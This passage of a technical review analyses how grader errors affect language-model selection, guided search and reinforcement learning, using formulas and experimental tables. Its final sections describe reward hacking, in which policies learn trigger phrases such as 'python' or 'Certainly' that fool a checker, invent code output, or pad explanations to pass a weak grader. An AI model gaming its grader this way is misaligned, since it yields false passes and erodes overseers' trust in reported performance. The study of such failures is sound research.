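| 0 | 0 | 30% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 18% | 80% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 30% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 18% | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 65% | 72% | 72% |

When α is zero, raising β to 0.4 does only slow convergence. When α is 0.2, the same change lowers the ceiling from 68% to 56%. Writing the limit as odds shows why:

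odds that the chosen solution is correct = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − β) / α]

The ceiling depends on the ratio (1 − β)/α, so false rejections lower it whenever correct solutions have to compete with falsely accepted ones. *OC-PRM*, an earlier version of the same work by Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, accurately describes the ceiling as set by the PRM's precision, but precision depends on both false acceptances and false rejections.

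Agrawal and colleagues are still right that α usually matters more for the ceiling. Lowering α by one percentage point raises the ratio about (1 − β)/α times as much as lowering β by one point, a factor that is above 1 for any grader better than chance. At α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, it is 3. A grader with a higher Youden's index (J) can therefore have a lower ceiling. For example, a grader with α = 0.1 and β = 0.4 has a J of 0.5 and a ceiling of 72%, while one with α = 0.2 and β = 0 has a J of 0.8 and a ceiling of 68%. At eight samples, however, the grader with the higher J is still ahead, by 68% to 65%.

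False rejections can also set a ceiling if they concentrate on certain problems. Suppose a grader never accepts a wrong solution but rejects every correct solution to a tenth of the problems, perhaps because it misreads their notation. Average accuracy then cannot exceed 90%, even with unlimited samples. Errors by checkers of final answers appear to cluster in this way. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checking failures on eight solutions to the same problem, although the difficulty of the problems may explain part of it.

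The ceiling differs from problem to problem because s, the share of attempts the policy gets right, varies. With α = 0.2 and β = 0, the ceiling is 68% when the policy is right 30% of the time but only 9% when it is right 2% of the time. An average s would hide the problems that the policy rarely solves. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average but almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems tested.

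By Iyengar's condition, grading every solution several times and taking a majority vote raises the ceiling only if it increases the acceptance rate of correct solutions by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. If voting raises 1 − β from 0.80 to 0.90 and α from 0.20 to 0.25, the ratio of the two falls from 4 to 3.6. In public data on language models that judge whole answers, extra votes lowered the ceiling on MATH-500, where a third of wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

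The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how PRISM, the contrastive training method described earlier, might affect a system that requires every step to pass. Suppose 30% of solutions are correct, all solutions have 20 steps, each wrong solution has one flawed step, and errors are independent. With the step-level rates from PRMBench, PRISM raises (1 − β)/α from 1.4 to 1.9, and the ceiling rises from 37% to 44%. But the system would have to sample about 22 solutions on average before one passed, compared with about 3 for the original PRM, so PRISM would perform worse with a small sampling budget and better with a large one.

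### What a stricter threshold can achieve

A grader that outputs scores has no fixed ceiling, because the user can raise the threshold. On the ROC curve, (1 − β)/α is the slope of the line from the origin to the grader's current point. If the curve starts steep and steadily flattens, a stricter threshold moves the point towards the origin and makes that line steeper. The grader then rejects more correct solutions, but it rejects wrong ones at a higher rate, so precision rises.

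Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out where this process ends. They study best-of-N and rejection sampling, which draws solutions one at a time until one scores above a threshold. If L is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of samples grows:

sL / (sL + 1 − s)

With s = 0.3, the limit is 68% for a slope of 5 and 90% for a slope of 20. It is 100% if some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one, because the curve then starts above the origin. Only the highest scores affect the limit, so a grader with few errors at a threshold of 0.5 can still have a low limit if a few wrong solutions get its highest scores.

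With small samples, other parts of the curve matter. The accuracy of best-of-2 is

s² + 2s(1 − s) × AUC

where AUC is the area under the ROC curve. It is also the probability that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one. Two graders with the same area therefore do equally well at N = 2, even if one has a steep slope at the origin and the other a shallow one. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to any fixed N cannot determine the limit. For any such results short of a perfect limit, they can construct graders that match them as closely as desired but end at 0% or 100%.

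In their experiments, the researchers had Qwen3 and Llama models score whole answers from 0 to 10, then compared the scores with whether the final answers were correct. On one GSM8K question, several graders gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3, after which their results diverged. Across the full GSM8K test set, graders with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few samples but differed with more. The theory also applies to a PRM whose step scores are combined into one number, though the experiments did not test that case.

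Sampling more solutions can also make best-of-N worse. Dorner and colleagues show that, for a single problem, this requires an ROC curve that is not concave, meaning that solutions in some higher range of scores are less likely to be correct than those in a lower range. Wrong solutions that exploit a grader's blind spot could cause this among the highest scores, where it does the most damage.

Dorner and colleagues prove a corresponding result for training, where the reward is 1 when a solution passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. As the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero, the best policy produces solutions in the same proportions as rejection sampling with that threshold. In this idealised case, training on the grades has the same ceiling as selecting with them.

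### Why early errors hurt guided search

A guided search uses step grades while the policy is still generating a solution. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps, the grader scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search keeps the best few and extends them. A search that keeps only one is greedy, and a false acceptance at an early step can then make the final answer wrong. If a greedy search on the pen problem keeps the step with the 14-dollar bill, later steps that build on it correctly will still lead to 7 dollars. In best-of-N, the same mistake would affect only one of several independent solutions.

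Irreversibility alone does not make guided search less accurate, however. Suppose 80% of proposed steps are sound at every point, α = 0.3 and β = 0.05 per step, and errors are independent. A greedy search that keeps the first step to pass chooses a sound one 93% of the time, so 47% of its ten-step solutions are sound, compared with 11% without grading. Sampling whole solutions until every step of one passes gives exactly the same 47%. The greedy search needs about 12 proposed steps instead of about 73, because it discards a rejected step immediately.

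Guided search falls behind when these assumptions fail, most obviously because early grades are less reliable. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between Qwen-PRM-7B's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N selects among complete solutions, so it can use later evidence, such as a contradiction at step 8 that exposes a mistake at step 3. Guided search must choose at step 3, and by step 8 all its remaining candidates may share the mistake. In Cinquin and colleagues' tests, the best beam search reached 71.9%, no better than best-of-8 at 72.7%, and generated considerably more text. The greedy searches, at 71.2% and 71.6%, were significantly worse than best-of-8.

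*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how such errors build up. A greedy search fails at a step if a partial solution that can no longer succeed outscores every one that still could. If this happens with a probability of 2% at each of 20 steps, the search fails about a third of the time. Proposing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good, but it also gives the grader more chances to overrate a bad one. Keeping w partial solutions helps, because at least w bad ones must then outscore all the good ones, but it does not remove the problem.

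Even a slight bias can accumulate over many steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a grader overrates one of two equally good options by a small fraction ε at every step. After H steps, the distribution of outputs differs from the correct one by an amount that grows in proportion to ε√H until it levels off. The paper's remedy lets the search erase earlier steps and try again.

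False rejections can also be irreversible, which weakens the argument that they only slow a search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent sampling, using 7-billion-parameter models. A problem counted as solved if any of a method's solutions had the right final answer. On GSM8K with a PRM, beam search was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one solution. With 32 solutions each, it was about 5 points behind on GSM8K and nearly 30 points behind on MATH.

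To find the cause, they examined failed searches guided by a value model, which estimates the chance of a correct answer from a partial solution. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, the search had at some point discarded every partial solution it had generated that could still succeed. These failures involve both errors because the grader ranks good partial solutions too low relative to bad ones. Independent sampling avoids them because it doesn't discard partial solutions. But this comparison counted any correct solution among the 32 as a success, and a system that must return one answer would still need a grader to choose it.

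### PRISM's search experiments

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether PRISM's lower false-acceptance rate improves best-of-N and guided beam search. They compared PRISM with the original Qwen-PRM-7B on 100 problems from MATH-500, on the AIME 2024 competition and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They generated the solutions with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On MATH-500, they also used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, because a PRM may be less reliable on text from an unfamiliar family of models.

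PRISM gave higher accuracy in every plotted setting, with gains of up to 33% for best-of-N and 22% for guided search. The best-of-N gains were especially large with the Llama policy. Although the PRM graded steps, accuracy here means correct final answers or working code, so the results do not show how often the chosen reasoning was sound. The small test sets also make the largest gains less certain. An accuracy near 50% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

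The experiments also don't test the theorem directly. The theorem concerns a system that picks one accepted solution, but the experiments used a weighted vote, which adds up the PRM's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. This vote has a different accuracy limit. Suppose that 30% of samples are correct and all give the same answer, and that the most common wrong answer appears in 20%. If the grader only accepts or rejects, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, the correct answer gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the wrong one gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With enough samples, the vote returns the correct answer every time, whereas picking one accepted solution is right at most 56% of the time.

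The vote fails if the grader consistently accepts one popular wrong answer. If it accepts that answer 95% of the time, the wrong answer has a weight of 0.19 and beats the correct one. Without false rejections, the correct answer would have a weight of 0.30 and win, so the outcome in this case depends on β.

PRISM also improved the trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections across thresholds, rather than only shifting the balance between them, so some of the gain may come from ranking solutions better overall. Comparing two thresholds on the same PRM, in a system that picks one accepted solution, would separate the effect of fewer false acceptances from that of a better grader.

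## What random grading errors do to a trained policy

A checker with random errors accepts each wrong solution with probability α and rejects each correct one with probability β, whatever the text looks like, so the policy cannot learn to cause these errors. Training on such grades can still work if Youden's index, J = 1 − α − β, is positive, because correct solutions then earn rewards more often than wrong ones. In all the training experiments below, the grader judged final answers or whole programs, so α and β are error rates for solutions, not steps.

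### Why the sign of J sets the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences for GRPO, taking one problem at a time. Let p be the share of the policy's solutions that are wrong. The average reward, which equals the share of solutions that the grader accepts, is then

q = (1 − β)(1 − p) + αp

Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, GRPO's normalisation gives an average advantage of (1 − β − q)/σ(p) for a correct solution and (α − q)/σ(p) for a wrong one. The gap between them is

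J / σ(p)

To find the speed of learning, Rad and colleagues reduce the policy to a single adjustable number, the log-odds of writing a wrong solution. An average update changes this number by −η × p(1 − p) × J/σ(p), where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) is small when nearly all solutions are right or nearly all are wrong, because there is then little to compare. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

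dp/dt = −η × [J / σ(p)] × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero. If J is above zero, the share of wrong solutions, p, shrinks towards 0. If J is zero, p drifts without any systematic change, and if J is below zero, p grows towards 1. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition. They conclude that when J is positive, grading errors affect how fast the policy learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches if training lasts long enough.

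One exception is a problem the policy never solves, where p is exactly 1 and the equation gives no change at any J. A fuller version of the model, with several correct and several wrong approaches to each problem, also predicts that when J is positive, the most common correct approach crowds out the other correct ones.

A step grader can supply this kind of reward if a solution passes only when all its steps do. In the earlier example with 20 steps, α = 0.3 and β = 0.05, this rule passed 36% of sound solutions and 11% of those with one flaw. J is therefore 0.65 for steps but only about 0.25 for solutions, so the model predicts that the policy still learns, but much more slowly.

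### The same J with different errors

As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues suggest that training time grows in proportion to 1/J, so a J of 0.5 would require about twice as many updates. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors multiply the average update by exactly J in Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation σ. In ordinary GRPO, the two kinds of error also change σ, in different ways. The table shows the gap J/σ for a perfect grader and for two graders with J = 0.3.

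| Share of solutions that are wrong | Perfect grader | Only false acceptances (α = 0.7) | Only false rejections (β = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.33 | 0.68 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.76 | 0.68 |

When 90% of solutions are wrong, a grader that makes only false rejections rewards just 3% of solutions, all of them correct. Because rewards are so rare, σ is small, and dividing by it gives each rewarded solution a large advantage. A grader that makes only false acceptances rewards 73% of solutions, most of them wrong. Once the policy is right 90% of the time, the grader that makes only false acceptances rejects 3% of solutions, all of them wrong, while the one that makes only false rejections rejects 73%, most of them correct.

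According to the equation for p, going from 90% wrong to 50% wrong takes about 1.7 times as many updates with false acceptances as with false rejections. Going from 50% to 10% takes about 1.7 times as many with false rejections as with false acceptances. The total from 90% to 10% is the same for either kind of error, about 2.8 times as many updates as with a perfect grader.

The difference persists late in training, when few solutions are wrong. If the grader makes any false rejections, the share of wrong solutions falls in proportion to 1/t:

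p ≈ √(β(1 − β)) / (ηJt)

Without false rejections, it falls in proportion to 1/t²:

p ≈ 4 / (η²Jt²)

Halving the remaining error then takes about 1.4 times the training so far, instead of 2 times. False rejections slow the last stage because even a nearly perfect policy still loses rewards at random, which keeps σ well above zero.

### Groups of eight

These formulas assume large groups. With a false rejection rate of β = 0.7 and a policy that is right 10% of the time, 78% of groups of eight earn no reward, compared with 43% under a perfect grader. With a false acceptance rate of α = 0.7 instead, only 8% of groups have equal rewards. Averaging GRPO's advantages over random groups of eight, including those with equal rewards, reduces the gap from 1.76 to 0.76 for the grader with false rejections and from 0.68 to 0.60 for the one with false acceptances. In groups of four, the gaps are 0.52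 and 0.49. A weak policy trained with small groups therefore benefits much less than the large-group formula suggests when the grader makes false rejections rather than false acceptances.

A very weak policy may get almost no signal even from an accurate checker. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K. Without examples in the prompt, the model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, so 99.4% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18% and the share of groups with a signal to about 80%.

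### When a KL penalty limits the final accuracy

The prediction that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy also assumes that nothing holds the policy back. GRPO's usual pull towards a reference model, known as the KL penalty, does hold it back. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors then lower the accuracy at which training settles. In their idealised version, each update fully balances reward against penalty, and training settles where

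odds of a correct solution = reference odds × e^(J / (λσ))

λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time, J is 0.3 and λ is 0.3. Accuracy then settles at about 74% if all the errors are false rejections, but approaches 100% if they are all false acceptances, because σ shrinks as the policy improves, which strengthens the effect of the reward. With λ = 0.1, both figures exceed 99%, so the type of error matters only when the penalty is fairly strong.

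Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different equation. With a KL penalty, the share of wrong solutions settles below its starting level if J is positive and above it if J is negative, but never reaches 0 or 1.

### Programs with randomly flipped grades

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests graded each program, and the researchers then randomly flipped the grades at chosen rates. They used groups of eight and no KL penalty, trained for 1,410 updates, and repeated each setting five times. The table shows average accuracy on 594 other problems, graded without flips. Before training, the model scored 12.8%.

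| J | α | β | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the size does not always. A J of −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while a J of 0.3 added only two or three points in the same number of updates. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer responses, which score zero when they exceed the length limit. This would add false rejections and push J further below zero. The runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy.

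At J = 0.3, false rejections did less damage than false acceptances. Rad and colleagues link this to the late-stage rates, but those rates imply the opposite, since the faster 1/t² decline applies to the grader without false rejections. The policy was also still wrong about 85% of the time, so it was far from the late stage. The calculation with σ fits the result better, because it gives an average gap about a quarter larger for false rejections at the starting accuracy with groups of eight.

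### How much random error training tolerates

Some experiments found very small losses in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. With rewards reversed for 50% of questions, the model did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%, although J was higher, at 0.4. These runs used PPO, an older training method that does not compare solutions within a group, so the formula J/σ does not apply to them directly.

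Hou's model also tolerated a moderate number of errors. With a perfect checker, its accuracy rose from 18.3% to 44.4% after 80 updates. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%. With 30% flipped, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain, measured after 60 updates on a different set of questions. The same noise did far more harm when Hou used the checker to pick one of 32 answers from the untrained model, where flipping 10% of verdicts lowered accuracy from 77% to 53%. In selection, a single false acceptance can determine which answer the system returns, whereas training averages over thousands of grades.

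Hou argues that GRPO's normalisation exactly cancels the weakening of the signal, but this would require the noise to rescale every reward in the same way. It does so only on average, and individual flips also add to the spread of rewards in a group. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, flipping 10% of the rewards reduces the average gap in normalised reward between right and wrong answers from 2.5 to about 1.8. A better explanation may be Adam, the training algorithm Hou used, which scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. A uniformly weaker gradient can then produce steps of nearly the same size.

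### Flipping whole groups or single solutions

Two sets of random errors can have the same α and β but different effects. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems, with 16 solutions per group and no KL penalty. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed. They flipped the results of all 16 solutions in a group together, of single solutions independently, or of single tests independently.

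Whole-group flips lowered scores only slightly at rates up to 30%. For Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean score of 89.0% at flip rates up to 20%, and was two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty: at a rate of 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and all the scores come from the same 90 validation problems. The best score reached during training fell by about 8 points at a rate of 40% and by about 30 at 50%.

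Independent flips did more damage than whole-group flips. At a rate of 10%, independent flips lowered the best score by 3.6 to 4.6 points for Qwen3 8B and by 3.0 to 3.9 points for GLM4 9B, although these figures come from only one or two runs each. Whole-group flips at the same rate lowered it by less than one point for both models.

Plesner and colleagues explain part of the difference. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so the comparisons within each group either stay intact or reverse together. With a flip rate of r, the average advantage is 1 − 2r times the clean one. Independent flips can reorder the solutions within a group and create comparisons where none should exist. If all 16 solutions are correct, flipping the whole group still leaves every reward equal, so the policy learns nothing. Flipping each solution with 10% probability produces unequal rewards in 81%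 of such groups, and each time the policy learns to avoid correct solutions.

### Experiments with larger losses

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses when they flipped rewards independently. They used Dr. GRPO and graded final answers on GSM8K and MATH. The table shows final accuracy measured against the true answers.

| Policy and problems | No errors | α = 0.1, β = 0.2 | α = 0.3, β = 0.4 |
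|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

With α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, Llama-3.2-1B fell 30.7 points to 35.0% on GSM8K. J was still 0.1, so the theory predicts slow learning.

Gupta and Joshi attribute some of these losses to the training setup, which had a fixed budget, a KL penalty and no clipping. Clipping limits how far an update can change the probability of any word, and restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Because the budget was fixed, it is hard to tell whether noise slowed learning or lowered the accuracy the policy would eventually reach.

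J also does not explain why Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing on MATH while Qwen3-4B lost half its accuracy under the same noise. The Llama family is not more robust in general. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed share of training problems incorrect reference answers. Their Llama model's results on mathematics worsened once at least half of the answers were incorrect. Its training reward hardly depended on that share, which suggests that the model was memorising incorrect answers. A model can do this only when the same errors return every time a problem comes up, not when each flip is random.

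Some models improve even when the rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards, with a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that clipping strengthens useful habits the model already has. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text. A gain on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned anything from a noisy grader.

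### Which random error costs more

At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues found false acceptances 1.4 points worse than false rejections. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on GSM8K, whose accuracy fell faster with false rejections. Sampling more solutions per problem did not close the gap to training without grading errors, and each increase helped less than the one before. This does not necessarily contradict "rate, not fate", because in Rad and colleagues' equation, more updates make up for the time lost to noise, while sampling more solutions per problem only makes each update more reliable.

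Other results suggest, less directly, that false rejections are worse. In Gupta and Joshi's *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), random errors mostly delayed learning, but an OLMo model ended at a lower accuracy when the checker rejected half of all correct answers. El Mansouri and colleagues also trained policies on two real reward models that judged whole solutions. One had an α of 0.02 and a β of 0.39, and the other an α of 0.22 and a β of 0.32. The first had the higher J (0.59 against 0.46) but led to lower accuracy in all three comparisons with uncorrected rewards, including 52.5% against 64.0% for Llama-3.2-1B. However, a reward model's errors are not random, and the researchers estimated the rates partly on correct answers they had altered, not on the policy's own mistakes.

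Two experiments do not separate the effects of false acceptances from those of false rejections. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of α and β, applying each kind of error to a whole group of solutions at once. If only false rejections occur, every solution in the group fails, and if only false acceptances occur, every solution passes. Either way, the group provides no training signal. If both occur, all the advantages reverse. Swapping α and β therefore does not change what the policy learns, apart from small effects of a penalty for badly formatted answers. In El Mansouri and colleagues' runs with Dr. GRPO, β was always 0.1 higher than α, so the two error rates did not vary independently.

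The policy's accuracy may explain the disagreement, although this is conjecture. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the policy was wrong more than 80% of the time, and at that error rate the calculation with σ favours false rejections. GSM8K is easier. El Mansouri and colleagues' Qwen3-0.6B reached 74% on it with clean rewards, so a policy of similar size may spend much of its training above 50%, where the calculation favours false acceptances. A longer training budget would have the same effect by bringing the policy closer to the late stage, where false rejections slow it most.

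Group size and the KL penalty could also contribute. Small groups remove most of the benefit of false rejections for a weak policy, and a strong KL penalty can hold a good policy back more when the errors are false rejections. Rad and colleagues used no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot have caused their result. The calculation also applies to each problem separately, and an average accuracy of 13% may combine many problems the policy never solves with a few it usually solves.

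A direct test would train the same initial policy twice on the same problems, swapping α and β between runs while holding J fixed, and compare the results on problems that were initially easy or hard for the policy. Repeating the test with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ, would show whether that division causes any difference between the runs. Without it, both errors weaken the average update equally, so any remaining difference would need another explanation.

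## What false acceptances do when the policy can learn to trigger them

A false-acceptance rate α is an average over the wrong solutions in a sample. If some of them pass because of a feature of the text, such as a stock phrase, the policy can learn to include that feature more often. The rate then rises during training even though the grader stays the same. The theory of random errors assumes that α is constant, so it does not cover such triggerable false acceptances.

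### Why a measured error rate goes out of date

Suppose 20% of a policy's solutions to a problem are correct. The grader accepts all of these and 2% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.98. If these errors are random, every kind of wrong solution earns a reward 2% of the time, while a correct solution always earns one. Training therefore makes all wrong solutions rarer, and the policy ends up almost always correct.

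Now suppose the 2% are the wrong solutions that contain a certain phrase, and that these always pass. They get the same reward as correct solutions, so training makes only the other wrong solutions rarer. If the two rewarded kinds keep their original ratio of 20 to 1.6, the policy ends up 93% correct. Every remaining wrong solution contains the phrase, so α is now 1 and J is 0.

More generally, if a share u of wrong solutions contains a trigger that always works, and the grader accepts a share α₀ of the others, then

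α = u + (1 − u)α₀

A test before training measures α at the initial value of u, which the policy can then change.

This example treats one problem in isolation. A real policy uses the same network for every problem. A phrase that triggers false acceptances on all of them earns rewards on every problem, while each correct answer needs its own calculation, so the phrase can spread faster than the ability to solve the problems. Once every solution contains the phrase, every solution passes, and GRPO has no differences in reward left to learn from.

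Agrawal and colleagues use the standard formula for training with a KL penalty to argue that overrated steps are especially harmful, but in that formula underrating a sound step has an equally large effect. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each step by e^(r/λ), where r is the step's score and λ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results. With λ = 0.2, raising a flawed step's score from 0.1 to 0.9 makes it 55 times as likely relative to its alternatives, and lowering a sound step's score from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts its relative probability by the same factor. The extra harm has to come from which steps the policy can find, since it can often replace a rejected sound step with another sound step that passes, whereas one kind of flawed step that passes everywhere is enough to make its reasoning worse.

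### Planted triggers in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted errors in a checker that judged only final answers. The policies had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each update used 64 new problems with four solutions each. An exact checker also ran throughout training, so the researchers could track both α and true accuracy.

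Some of the faulty checkers accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Others accepted any solution that contained a particular word. The table shows the share of single attempts at 500 new problems that were correct after up to 500 updates.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, α = 0.5 | 82.2% | 87.4% |
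| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training with a perfect checker raised Qwen3's score from 20.6% to 85.6%, but with the "python" trigger it ended at 0.6%. Random errors lowered its score by at most about six points, even though the checker accepted half of all wrong answers.

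With the checkers that accepted approximate answers, α was close to 1 by about the fiftieth update. Almost every solution then earned a reward, and learning plateaued. The policies kept what they had learned because approximate answers are related to correct ones.

The two words had different effects because the policies learned different habits along with them. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum as before. Those rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text and invented its output instead of doing the arithmetic. In one example, the policy gave about −33 for a sum that equals 79.637.

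The plateau with "Certainly" reflects a loss of reliability more than of ability. After training with "Certainly", Qwen3 solved 90% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91% after training with a perfect checker. After training with "python", the figure was only 4%, down from 86% before training.

### Which triggers cause collapse

Two properties of a trigger, both measurable before training, helped to explain the outcomes. One is how often the untrained policy already produces it. The other, which the researchers call conditional advantage, measures whether solutions with the trigger tend to be better than others. If S is the set of solutions that contain trigger t, and A*ᵢ is the advantage solution i would receive from a perfect checker, then

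C(t) = average of A*ᵢ over the solutions in S

Suppose two of four solutions to a problem are correct. With a perfect checker, the correct solutions get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones get −1. A phrase that appears in both correct solutions and one wrong solution has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

The researchers trained OLMo3-7B separately with 51 different three-word triggers. Four of them illustrate the pattern.

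| Trigger | Share of solutions before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less common, and it faded before it could spread. An uncommon trigger with a positive conditional advantage can still spread, because learning to solve the problems also makes the trigger more frequent.

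For "reason step by", α was only about 13% at the start, so J was about 0.87. The theory of random errors would predict only slightly slower learning. But the candidate triggers all appeared in 5% to 15% of solutions, so the experiment did not test rarer ones, such as a trigger that appears in one solution in a thousand. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and that trigger had no effect on it.

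A lower α can even lead to a worse result. When the checker accepted approximate answers on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer false acceptances at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Triggers did less damage when they worked less reliably. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. This fits the earlier example, because a wrong solution that passes half the time earns less on average than a correct one. Triggers that were hard to produce also did less damage. When the checker accepted any solution whose length fell within a certain range, α mostly stayed below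 0.3 and learning was only delayed.

The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. Using the perfect checker for one update in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it for every second update. In most cases, the policies kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Grading cited reasons against an exact standard

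*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) weakened a perfect grader in ways that resemble common shortcuts, rather than with planted words, which are artificial. Its graders judged the reasons cited in an explanation. This is closer to grading steps than checking answers is, but the explanations were not step-by-step solutions to math problems.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, had to explain why a program had allowed or blocked a request from an AI agent. The program applied an ordered list of rules to ten features of the request, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contained passwords. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a computer can check them all and find every minimal sufficient reason for each decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but would no longer settle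 it if any feature were removed from the set.

Suppose the program blocks a request because it would send passwords to a public website. The two features "contains passwords" and "public website" are the minimal sufficient reason. The exact grader measures precision, which is the share of cited features that belong to such a reason, and recall, which is the share of the reason's features that the explanation cites. If a decision has several minimal sufficient reasons, features from any of them count toward precision, and recall is measured on the reason that the explanation covers best. The true reward is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites only the two features scores 1. If it also cites six irrelevant features, its precision falls to 0.25 and its score to 0.4.

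One of the weakened graders, the sufficiency proxy, checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. A sufficient set stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added, so the padded explanation still scores 1.

Before training on a grader, the researchers audited it with prepared explanations that were accurate, incomplete, padded with every feature, or wrong. Selection error is the probability that the grader prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, counting ties as half. It is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. If every explanation were either good or bad, selection error would equal 1 minus the area under the ROC curve.

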